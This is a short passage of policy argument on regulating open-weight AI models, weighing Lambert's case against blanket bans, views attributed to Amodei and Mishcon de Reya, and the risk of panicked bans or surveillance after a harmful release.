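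Lambert's argument is a good reason not to ban all open models, but a much weaker reason to publish a particular dangerous one, because a country can withhold that model and still lead in other open models. Amodei also opposes a blanket ban, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, recommends basing rules more on capability and risk than on openness.

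Supporters of open weights have reason to worry about relying on society to respond later. Alexander expects a frightened government to "ban everything" after the first deaths, and Mowshowitz fears that it might turn to mass surveillance if it could no longer control the models. A ban written in a panic would probably cover far more models than the one that caused the harm, and if Lambert is right, its effects would continue after it was lifted. Careful checks on the few most dangerous models before release would be a much smaller restriction.
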